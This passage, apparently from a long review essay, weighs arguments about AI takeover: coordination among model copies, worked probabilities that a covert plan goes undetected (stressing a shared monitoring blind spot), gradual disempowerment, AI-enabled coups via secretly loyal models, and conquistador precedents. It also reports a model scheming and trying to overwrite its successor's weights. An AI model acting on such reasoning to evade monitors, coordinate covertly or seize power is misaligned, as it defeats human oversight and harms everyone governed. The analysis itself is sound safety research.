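The word "acting" also leaves out most of the difficulty. The ten instances have to do ten different things, in a workable order, at about the same time. Sharing weights might give them the same inclinations, but the copy at the bank still has to know when to act. It could get a message, or it could respond to a public event that every copy recognises as the signal, as in Christiano's account of systems that watch one another for defections. Somebody must also have chosen ten roles that are enough to succeed. Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems that share a model, data or instructions can make correlated errors, but matching errors would not produce the ten different steps needed. Experiments are needed to find out how well copies of one model coordinate.

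### A joint plan has to spread unnoticed

Suppose the instances do manage to agree. They still have to prepare, and each preparation is something that a person or a monitoring system might notice. In a second invented example, the plan takes 1,000 separate acts, such as copying a password or altering a log, and each has a 0.5% chance of detection. If the checks are independent, the chance that every act goes unnoticed is

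0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%.

If there is also a 20% chance that all the checks share one blind spot that hides every act, the plan goes wholly unnoticed in that 20% of cases and in 0.7% of the rest, or about 20.5% overall. Almost all of the AIs' chance of going unnoticed comes from the blind spot. Making the existing checks stricter would hardly lower the 20.5% figure, but adding a check that works on a different principle might lower it a lot.

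A bank's auditors, a software firm's reviewers and a ministry's officials look for different things, so a blind spot of this kind is not very likely if each group does its own checking. It becomes more likely if all three hand the checking to one AI model, and more likely still if that is the model they are trying to check. Concentration is therefore the most important part of the footprint here.

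The calculation assumes that any detection ends the plan, but in practice someone also has to understand what they have found. With independent checks, people would catch about five of the 1,000 acts on average. If they dismissed up to ten of these as ordinary bugs, the plan would survive about 99% of the time. But investigators who become suspicious can also go back through old logs, which the example doesn't account for.

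The AIs also cannot tell whether they are in the favorable fifth of cases. The system in the earlier example would therefore not join a takeover, because it had to be 90% sure of success first.

The number of acts needed also depends on ability. A better planner might do the job in 100 acts instead of 1,000, and with independent checks, all 100 would go unnoticed 61% of the time. Better planning, like a blind spot in the checks, therefore improves the chance of escaping detection, and the need for secrecy makes it more important than supporters of the argument from reach usually admit. Wide deployment might also reduce the number of acts by making some break-ins unnecessary, but a plan that relies on many scattered instances needs more messages and more preparation in more places.

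### Early movers expose the rest

If some instances act too soon, they warn everybody. Shared weights then become a handicap, because a company that catches one copy of a model learns more about the other copies than a government that catches one rebel learns about the rebel's neighbours. The company can also withdraw every copy.

Karnofsky replies to a general form of this objection, that people would see warning signs and stop a takeover early. He expects some warning signs, but in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* he compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions. In these, people mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, then go quickly from "not fighting" to "fighting" once they see a chance to band together and win.

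The comparison shows that people can seem calm while many of them are willing to fight, but not that AIs could judge the right moment to act. People considering revolt can sound out friends, watch the size of a crowd and go home if it is small. An AI instance that can see only its own invoices has much less information. Even so, many human revolts start too early and fail. Karnofsky himself expects bugs and unusual conditions to occasionally lead AIs to try to steal, lie or exploit security holes and get caught, which would give the authorities something to investigate.

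A different reply is that people will see the warning signs and do little. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this case in *Will there be warning shots?*, which accompanies their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an OpenAI model had already lied, schemed and attempted to overwrite its successor's weights, and that the world responded with "a collective shrug". They add that after COVID, governments largely failed to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though the pandemic could plausibly have started with a laboratory leak.

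Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that anyone could interpret the signs. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* they tell the story of OceanGate, whose submersible *Titan* took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. OceanGate fitted the hull with sensors and cited them in answer to people who said it would fail. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull, but nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. The vessel made several more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI companies also have measurements but no theory of which readings are dangerous.

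*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers AI-caused pandemics, various military uses of AI, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A useful warning has to be likely to happen and come early enough for people to react. The paper reaches a similarly gloomy conclusion, that it is quite plausible no event will produce an adequate response.

These are reasonable grounds for pessimism about laws and treaties, but they are less convincing when applied to a bank that finds money missing. The bank can cancel an AI model's login without understanding how the model thinks, just as OceanGate could have stopped diving without knowing what had gone wrong in the hull. The danger is greater when a misbehaving instance does its employer no obvious harm, or when the developer retrains the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare and everyone keeps using it.

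Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason to take the early-mover objection more seriously for human-level AI. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write, so any clear AI disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. The argument from reach is about weaker systems, so its supporters cannot assume the flawless secrecy of a superintelligence. They have to rely on people misreading or ignoring those systems' mistakes.

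### Rivals and defenders resist

Many companies and governments will have AI. If one model tries to take over, the others might help stop it, either because their owners tell them to or because they have plans of their own.

Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. He answers that it fails if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and will coordinate against them, because the outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That is true, but it assumes the coordination that critics dispute. Two models can both have the wrong goals without having the same goals. A model that wants high scores on its own tasks has no obvious reason to help a rival company's model rule the world, and it might gain a good deal by reporting it. Karnofsky's reply works only if the AIs have what Carlsmith calls a coordination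 advantage and also agree on how to divide what they gain.

His reply is much stronger if copies of one model do most of the AI work. Ten companies that all rent the same model don't balance one another, and a bank that uses one copy to guard against another may have no independent defender.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), gives a reason to think that rivals could catch up. A would-be ruler has to overpower everyone, while a competitor only has to build something that blocks the attempt, which usually takes less time. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in 1945, and even then it did not gain control of the world. One case can't establish a general rule, and with AI the interval between discovery and use might be far shorter. But the argument is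 stronger for a human-level model, which starts without a large lead in ability.

However, a balance among AIs would not necessarily keep people in charge. In Wu's worst case, several competing AIs rule the Earth together and use humans as slaves. This would give people little protection, though Wu thinks extinction would be less likely than under a single AI, because each AI might obstruct a rival's attempt to wipe people out. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* also points out that every later AI must either be safe or be one that existing AIs can stop. Each new release may therefore upset a balance that had held until then.

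Human defenders can use AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Google found potential security flaws more effectively after adding language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Defenders can search their own systems for weaknesses before an attacker does. They can also protect the systems an attacker would target with email filters, hardened infrastructure and financial controls, whatever the attacker's motives. But much of this defense is designed to keep outsiders out, and a deployed model already has a valid login. Financial controls are the better comparison because banks designed them to guard against dishonest employees.

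### Holding power is harder than disrupting

Sienicki and Sienicki do not assume that a very bad disaster would be permanent. They distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, and ask for separate evidence of how each would happen. People live in many places and different circumstances, and communities may go on cooperating locally after national systems fail. Past disasters have killed enormous numbers of people without ending every prospect of recovery.

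They write the probability of a permanent loss, P(E), as

P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E without C),

where C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and Q is the chance that people avoid every permanent loss if one happens. To take invented numbers again, if the catastrophe has a 10% chance and Q is 95%, the first term comes to 0.5%. Most arguments about reach concern P(C), since wider access allows greater damage. An argument for takeover by force also has to explain why Q would be low.

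Wide deployment could also lower Q. Backup systems that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same suppliers, communications or AI model. The last term, P(E without C), covers a permanent loss without a disaster, such as a slow transfer of decisions that people eventually cannot reverse.

Causing a catastrophe may need no coordination. Sienicki and Sienicki cite Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), who modelled interdependent networks such as electricity and communications. In the model, failures could cascade between the networks, making the combined system more fragile than either network alone. In a vulnerable enough system, a single act might start a cascade that continues after the AI has stopped. Whether real infrastructure behaves like the model depends on its connections and safeguards.

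But a cascade is a poor way to take power. An AI that brings down the electricity grid may cut off its own servers, and it then has to govern, or at least restrain, a frightened population while somebody repairs the lines. The best reply is that an AI would do better to keep services running and make people afraid to interfere. Karnofsky's hidden headquarters works this way, since it only has to become too dangerous to attack. Even so, the AIs would have to keep cooperating to maintain it long after any surprise has passed.

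### How much ability reach can replace

Sienicki and Sienicki also reject the claim that only a superintelligence could cause serious systemic harm. They argue that a system with limited abilities can have large effects if people deploy it widely or give it a critical job, while a brilliant system with no tools and no audience may have very little effect. But they say explicitly that this doesn't show that current or moderately capable systems could cause a permanent catastrophe. They therefore support the harm claim described earlier but leave the replacement claim unproven.

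Sienicki and Sienicki express an AI's effective power as a function of its cognitive abilities, autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination, given the institutions around it. They don't say how these factors combine, but the argument depends on it. If the factors add, more authority can make up for less ability, but if they multiply, a model with enormous access and no coordination has almost no power to take over, because one factor near zero makes the whole product small. The two worked examples suggest something closer to multiplication for plans in which every part must succeed, and closer to addition where spare instances can fill the gaps. They warn against a universal formula of either kind, because different routes to catastrophe need different things.

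### The opposite objection: a capable enough AI would get access anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares focus on an AI's capability rather than its reach. They think that once a rogue superintelligence exists, humanity has essentially lost already, and that such an AI would not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down at the last moment. Their *Resources for Chapter 6*, which accompanies a chapter called "We'd Lose", describes any attempt to counter, contain or keep up with such an AI as "a dicey affair". On this view, how widely a superintelligence is deployed would indicate little about the danger. A developer who gave it one narrow permission would be hardly safer than one who gave it a thousand, because it would get the rest on its own.

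If they are right about superintelligence, wide deployment isn't necessary for a takeover. It might still be enough, or at least help, for a much less intelligent model. Their argument supports neither possibility, because a human-level model lacks the abilities that would let an AI do without access. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject even the claim about superintelligence, because they see no useful sense in which AI will be more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. If they are wrong about that, their limits on access would face an AI that could plan around those limits.

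*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the story of Sable, the fictional AI that takes over in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, with one in which increasingly capable systems become embedded in AI laboratories and national-security institutions. The writer finds the second story more realistic because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability. The writer also thinks that people should be able to see some warning signs of such an outcome, given what the last few years have taught.

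## Losing control through dependence, without a plan to take over

Coordination and secret planning are the weak points of the argument from reach. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a way for people to lose control that requires neither. Firms, governments and individuals hand work to AI because it does it better or more cheaply. Even if no AI seeks power, people gradually lose the ability to steer the institutions they live under. By the time people object, those institutions no longer depend on them.

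### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people, even if imperfectly. First, people steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, institutions need people to do the work, pay the taxes and follow the orders, so an institution that ruins its people tends to fail. This second protection is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI does the work, that protection disappears, and deliberate influence weakens too, because a strike achieves nothing when nobody needs the workers.

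People's economic influence depends heavily on wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Once firms can use AI for nearly any job, most people lose their main source of income, and a firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to competitors that don't. Expectations speed this up, because people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled applicants and more reason to automate.

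People could grow richer while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep their wealth but lose their share of influence, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that AIs direct 5% of all spending towards purposes no person chose, and that this spending grows by 20% a year while the spending people direct grows by 3%. AI spending overtakes human spending in the 20th year, when people have about 1.8 times as much to spend as at the start. After 40 years they have more than three times as much, but direct only about 4% of all spending. AIs could then outbid them for land and energy, and relative disempowerment could become absolute.

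Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its believers died out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going without human believers. Tom Davidson accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of the argument, but he expects people with money to keep paying for culture that is good for them.

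States need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on income from oil or similar sources and can ignore its citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but oil hasn't made Norway a dictatorship. Even a harsh oil state needs human police, who might refuse to shoot. An automated security force would remove that check, so the danger may be greater than it is in oil states.

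These changes also interfere with the obvious remedies. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on the state for their income just as it stops depending on them.

### From a software subscription to civil war

AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes such a process from start to finish. In the scenario, technology companies start selling an assistant that studies a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them, and firms that keep human managers fall behind. At this stage, any firm could still cancel its subscription and accept losing some business.

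Then the most automated firms, in materials, construction, property and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another because they negotiate faster. They form what Critch calls a "production web", and with robotic factories they can supply everything they need. Within a few years they retire nearly all their workers on generous terms. A firm that wanted to return to human labor would have to rehire its retired workers and keep up with suppliers that close deals faster than its staff could read them.

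Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can easily prove harm in court. Countries with loose rules boom, while those with strict rules relax them or lose importance. When some people finally ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people die out.

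No single decision in the story is fatal. Early on, each board could reverse course alone, at some disadvantage to itself, but later they would all have to do so together. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person is distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. In a second version of his story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and the result is the same. Correcting one company or one AI would therefore not prevent this outcome.

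The ending is the least convincing part. If the AIs serve their shareholders, it is hard to see why they would destroy the air those shareholders breathe. When readers raised this, Critch answered that each board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive, finds that the meetings slow the company down, and tells the executive to carry on without them. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree. This explains very well how boards could lose oversight, but not why they would still fail to agree once they were running out of oxygen.

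### Slow decline and sudden collapse

Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a similar drift, but one caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals. Trial and error can more easily train a system to reduce reported crime than to make people safer, because reports are easy to count. A police force run this way ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors in ever more profitable companies try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. People correct the worst measures until the system becomes too complicated for them to correct. Christiano expects honest disagreement throughout about whether anything has gone wrong, since people really will be getting richer. In part II, this world ends in a sudden breakdown.

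*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also combines slow causes with a sudden end. It contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms from many systems weaken society until a shock brings it down. In the paper's example, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed trust, and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust obstructs repairs, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

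Nobody, including the AIs, is in control at the end of that story. It describes a collapse, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* the institutions may run smoothly without serving people. Kasirzadeh also has to explain why the collapse would be permanent, since people have recovered from earlier ones. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which spread disruption everywhere very quickly. But the world recovered from the pandemic too.

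### Who holds the power that people lose

The argument from reach concerns what a misaligned model could do with its many positions. Gradual disempowerment could happen with forty models from forty companies, each doing roughly what its user asked, and removing any one of them would change very little. The loss of control would come almost entirely from people's dependence on AI, rather than from the concentration of deployment in one model.

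For that reason, gradual disempowerment mostly replaces the claim about a model's leverage instead of supporting it. A fall in labour's share of income would be evidence that people are losing influence, but not that any model would misuse its access to a bank. The argument also requires highly capable AI. The AI must be able to outcompete people in almost every role, though it doesn't have to be able to outplan humanity.

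*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats systemic drift and the strategy of a single AI as independent routes to the same outcome, in which people's formal authority has no effect. In its single-agent route, an AI that aims at human welfare has reason to manage people's power to override it, even without competition. The outcome would be as bad by either route, but the two need different remedies, since cancelling a model's permissions can stop a single agent but does nothing about competition between firms.

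The two arguments overlap in places. A society that can't function without AI will struggle to remove a misaligned model that appears later, as Christiano warned when describing 100 billion AI "employees". Power that starts out dispersed might also become concentrated. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) count the voluntary handover of decisions under competitive pressure as one form of AI takeover, distinct from an AI's own attempt to gain power. They expect one AI eventually to dominate the rest, because software is almost free to copy and small advantages compound. But their forecast is about AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, so it can't show that wide deployment makes up for a lack of superhuman ability.

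### Whether law and property would protect people

Davidson objects that people would lose their wages but not their investments. If AIs can't own anything, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AIs can own property, governments could tax their earnings at more than 50%. He expects extreme inequality among people, with some of them still in charge. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents, similarly relies on governments being able to tax and redistribute, and on people keeping the power to vote and regulate.

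Kulveit replied to Davidson that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. He added that formal owners can lose control of what they own. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how it is spent. Another commenter pointed out that kings gave up their powers after revolutions and beheadings, which looks more like an ordinary takeover than a quiet loss of control. That is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't refute Kulveit's point about the state. People who live entirely on investments would have no way to earn a living if the state stopped enforcing their property rights, whereas a worker who lost her savings could still earn one.

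*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a formal version of this worry. As AI stops depending on people, its gains from trading with them fall to zero. People's bargaining position then holds only while

AI's dependence on people + AI's cost of conflict > the share of resources people need.

Economic growth doesn't by itself help people, because an AI that doesn't care about them has no reason to give them even a small share of it. The same is true if a few people control the AI and don't care about everyone else.

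In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi suggested giving AIs property rights so that they would rely on the property system and avoid undermining it by robbing or killing people. This might deter AIs from seizing power, but it would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, and could make it worse by letting AIs accumulate the wealth that Davidson says they would otherwise lack.

### Whether people could switch or turn back

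In Critch's story, competition causes the loss of control. A firm that drops one AI manager hires another, and picks whichever makes more money. Competition also lets a customer drop a supplier whose AI behaves badly, which is a good answer to fears about one dominant model but not to Critch's story.

Davidson doubts that the pressure would be so strong at the top. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and the dozens of people who run them deal with one another repeatedly, so they could agree to stop before they all lost power. Kulveit replies that the person nominally in charge of a state or large company is often closer to its servant. The pressure may also build unevenly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of humans and AI. The humans on those teams would have reason to defend the arrangement.

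A slow process should give people time to react, and Davidson would rather leave much of the work until the problem is easier to understand. But people may forget how to do without AI while they wait. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this by assuming that learning requires existing skill and practice, and that disuse causes forgetting. In the model, human skill collapses suddenly when AI capability rises above about 0.85 on the model's scale, and the loss is hard to reverse. Occasional AI failures help by keeping people in practice. The model is deliberately simple, so the threshold is not a measurement of real hospitals or ministries.

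Even a severe loss of skill might not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. A country that had forgotten how to run its hospitals could spend ten years training doctors, if the AI kept treating patients in the meantime and nobody blocked the effort. Growiec and Prettner are more pessimistic because they expect AI's abilities to grow much faster than people's.

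### Whether aligned AI and public resistance would stop it

Honest AI advisers could warn people that they were losing control. Davidson therefore thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinct from other AI risks when AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, and he doubits this condition would last. Companies would set millions of AIs to work on alignment. The AIs would either improve it or sabotage the work, and sabotage would lead to the familiar kind of takeover, in which AI seeks power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

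The risk depends largely on whom the AI serves. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, not any particular official or citizen. Davidson describes a case where companies stop selling truthful AI because it makes them look bad and customers prefer to hear that all is well. He finds this coherent but unlikely, and thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good thing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly allows that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a patient who lets a machine choose her treatment hasn't lost control if she gets well and can still refuse the treatment.

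Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism of both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, that in their scenarios every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect, as depositors do when they empty a sound bank because of a rumour, so fear of AI could produce mass movements and political conflict long before AI could run everything. The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the opposite possibility, that institutions may already be too impaired to notice and correct the problem.

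Kulveit and colleagues think people can intervene. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes. But they expect such limits to be stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but resistance would be most effective early, while people can still stop an economy by refusing to work.

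## Power gained from position in coups and conquests

A few dozen soldiers have sometimes taken over a country of millions, even though the government had far more troops. Writers on AI takeover cite cases like these as evidence that being in the right place can matter more than being cleverer or stronger than everyone else. Most of their examples come from military coups and the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s.

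### Why soldiers join a coup

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. In such a game, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Most officers don't want to shoot at their own army, and nobody wants to be on the losing side, so each officer joins the side he expects the others to join, even if he dislikes it.

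Plotters therefore have to convince the army that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact". They seize the main radio station and announce that the senior generals are with them. Tom Davidson described another of Singh's examples in episode 46 of AXRP (Filan 2025). A plotter calls the top commanders to a meeting and tells them that they have all agreed to a coup. Each commander thinks the others may have agreed, so nobody objects, and they all take the silence as confirmation.

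Christiano's AI systems are in much the same position as these officers, because they obey or rebel according to what they expect of one another. Singh's theory also explains how a minority can win. A tenth of the army might storm the key buildings and frighten the commanders into silence. The other nine tenths may prefer the old government, but they can't safely find out that they agree. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) reports that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that only ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. The Ghanaian figure is a little misleading, because the coup's leader, Jerry Rawlings, was famous and had already ruled the country in 1979.

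### Which plotters succeed

Singh counted 238 successful coups, about half of all attempts. He sorts plotters into three groups by rank (generals, majors and colonels, and captains and below) and finds that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, instead divide officers by whether they belong to the political elite. In their data on 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017, elite officers succeeded 76.4% of the time and other officers 29%.

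Under this scheme, a plotter's position can change while his rank stays the same. Albrecht and colleagues classify Egypt's 1952 coup, led by Colonel Nasser, as a coup by outsiders, although a general took part. Two years later Nasser, still a colonel but now a member of the ruling junta, ousted that general, which they classify as an elite coup.

The gap between 76% and 29% is good evidence that position matters, since members of a junta are unlikely to be so much cleverer than other officers. It is less clear why position helps. Singh argues that people believe a general who says the army supports him. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that higher rank may simply bring more troops and weapons. Insiders may also be better at choosing when to act.

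If Singh is right, the comparison with coups gives the argument from reach only limited support. The majors and colonels in his middle group command the fighting units, yet their coups succeed less often than those of generals, who have authority. A widely deployed model is more like a colonel, or perhaps someone of lower rank, because it has access to the equipment but nobody would take its word for who governs the country.

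Plotters with excellent access can also fail. In August 1991 a group that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recounts that they doubted their own troops would obey them. The coup collapsed within three days. The Turkish plotters of 2016 also failed, although they seized the state broadcaster TRT, the channel CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*. This case, which The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* discusses, is a problem for Singh's theory, which stresses control of information. Singh could answer that President Erdoğan still reached viewers by video call, so the plotters never had sole control of broadcasting.

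Most coups also happen in countries unlike those that lead in AI. *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, from the Institute for Advanced Study, reports 29 coups and attempts between 2010 and the time it was written, 22 of them in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' development ranking. Soldiers in established democracies expect one another to refuse to take part in a coup.

### When AI replaces soldiers and officials

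Winning over the army isn't enough if nobody will work for the new government. Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with it. He thinks powerful AI could weaken this check, since a ruler could use it to replace people who refused to cooperate.

In their report, Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a small group of people seize a state. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking.

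The simplest route to a coup is to replace staff with AI that is loyal to one person. Today a president who wants to break the law needs officials to process his orders and soldiers to carry them out, and some will refuse or talk to the press. As commander-in-chief, he could insist that military robots obey him. Their designers might train them to follow both the president and the law without settling what happens when the two conflict. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with only 10% of the army's AI systems loyal to the plotters, if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

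The loyalty might instead be secret. The chief executive of an AI company could have its internal AI systems make the next generation of models loyal to him. Those models could do the same to their successors, and the military could eventually buy a model that was secretly loyal to him. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre or hack everyone else.

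The plotters in all these cases are human, but some of the steps would work just as well for a misaligned model. If AI does the jobs of officials and soldiers, fewer people are in a position to refuse an illegal order, whether a person or a model gives it. Davidson and colleagues also see a close analogy between secret loyalty and scheming, in which a model hides aims it picked up in training. The main difference is that someone gives the model a secret loyalty on purpose. A misaligned model that did AI research might try to pass on its own aims to the models it helped build, but it would have no chief executive to send away staff who might notice.

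Other steps depend on a human leader. A president has legal authority, which gives people a reason to build systems that obey him. AI systems loyal to one person can also coordinate by acting on that person's order, without guessing at one another's intentions. Instances of a misaligned model have no such leader, so they would have to agree among themselves on a plan and when to act, which critics find the hardest step to believe. Exclusive access to superhuman AI is an advantage in ability, so it doesn't support the claim that reach can replace ability.

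In one of the report's scenarios, most of a country's military personnel use the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. Plotters hack the adviser, and it tells all its users at once that the coup has broad support and is already complete. The message serves the same purpose as a broadcast from the captured radio station, but each officer hears it from an adviser he already trusts. If he phones a colleague to check, the colleague has heard the same thing.

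A misaligned AI adviser could tell officers a simple lie, which would require neither hacking nor exceptional intelligence. The officers would have to rely on the same model, since five competing advisers would give them conflicting reports. Even then, copies of the model would have to start lying at the same time, and the officers would soon ask who was in charge. Unless the model could name a general or use robots to occupy the ministries, it would cause little more than brief confusion. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several independent providers, but warn that this may not help if all the providers used one company's AI to design their systems.

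People might also stage a coup using AI they don't know is misaligned, a possibility the report accepts, and succeed for a while before the AI takes power from them. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, adds that the leader of such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it. This looks like the most plausible route for a model of roughly human ability, because a person would supply the plan, the authority and the signal to begin, and would get rid of many of the people who might have stopped the model later. The model would still have to coordinate its copies to take power from that person.

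### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, makes a more ambitious comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He argues against the assumption that an AI would need godlike technology, or more power than the rest of the world combined, to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. (*Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) puts his force at about 400 men and the empire's population at about six million.) The Aztecs warily welcomed him into their capital, Tenochtitlán, where he took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and absorbed the survivors. The Aztecs then drove him out of the city. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies and defeated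 them.

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor to a peaceful meeting, kidnapped him and gave orders through him. Later he and his successors ruled through puppet rulers, and the Spanish did not crush the last serious resistance until 1572. The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513 he captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from richer states, some of which had more cannon than he did.

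Kokotajlo thinks better technology was part of the reason, but he doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He credits the rest to strategic and diplomatic skill, which the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, he described takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. A conqueror offers a better "Schelling point" than his rivals, a choice people settle on because each expects the others to make it. The conqueror can start small, since each victory brings allies for the next battle. This is close to Singh's theory, although Kokotajlo applies it to wars that lasted for years.

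The conquerors began as outsiders with almost no position. Cortés and Pizarro each gained one by capturing an emperor whose subjects were used to obeying him, and could then give orders through the empire's own chain of command. This supports the idea that a small group can control a large system from the right position. But on Kokotajlo's account, they gained that position by outwitting their opponents. The cases therefore suggest that a modest advantage in ability can be enough, which is the discount claim, but they don't show that a conqueror can succeed without any such advantage.

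*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the same history to illustrate a huge gap in ability, whereas Kokotajlo sees a fairly small one. It suggests that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as outmatched as the Aztecs were by the Spanish.

### Disease, allies and technology

Several readers objected that disease accounted for most of the Spanish success, citing popular histories such as Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. An epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the succession led to civil war. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had entered their capital, that it struck his native allies too, and that the final battle was still hard. Disease played no part in Afonso's victories.

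The reply is reasonable for Mexico but less convincing for Peru, where losing its leaders may have weakened the empire much more than one would guess from the number of survivors. Afonso's conquest owes the least to disease, but it is also the least like a takeover because he only wanted ports.

Local allies are a bigger difficulty. By Kokotajlo's own figure, 98% of Cortés's army was native. A commenter on his talk, citing the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, points out that many local peoples were already enemies and wanted allies against the strongest power in the area. The Spanish also left native rulers and tribute systems mostly in place for years. It is therefore misleading to say that 500 men conquered Mexico, because they joined a war between much larger forces and came out on top, partly by breaking promises to their allies.

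Kokotajlo accepts that diplomacy is important and suggests that an AI might likewise win by advising one human faction. This makes the scenario more believable, but it requires a faction with an army and a reason to fight, and an adviser good enough to end up in charge of that faction.

After the talk, Filan suggested that armour which Aztec weapons could hardly pierce gave the Spanish an almost godlike advantage. Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the expedition was nearly wiped out several times. Spanish guns took two minutes to reload. Kokotajlo is probably right that the Spanish were far from invincible, but they had horses and steel, which the Aztecs had never faced. The Aztecs also had no way to attack Spain, whereas people can reach the data centres where a model runs.

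### From past cases to AI

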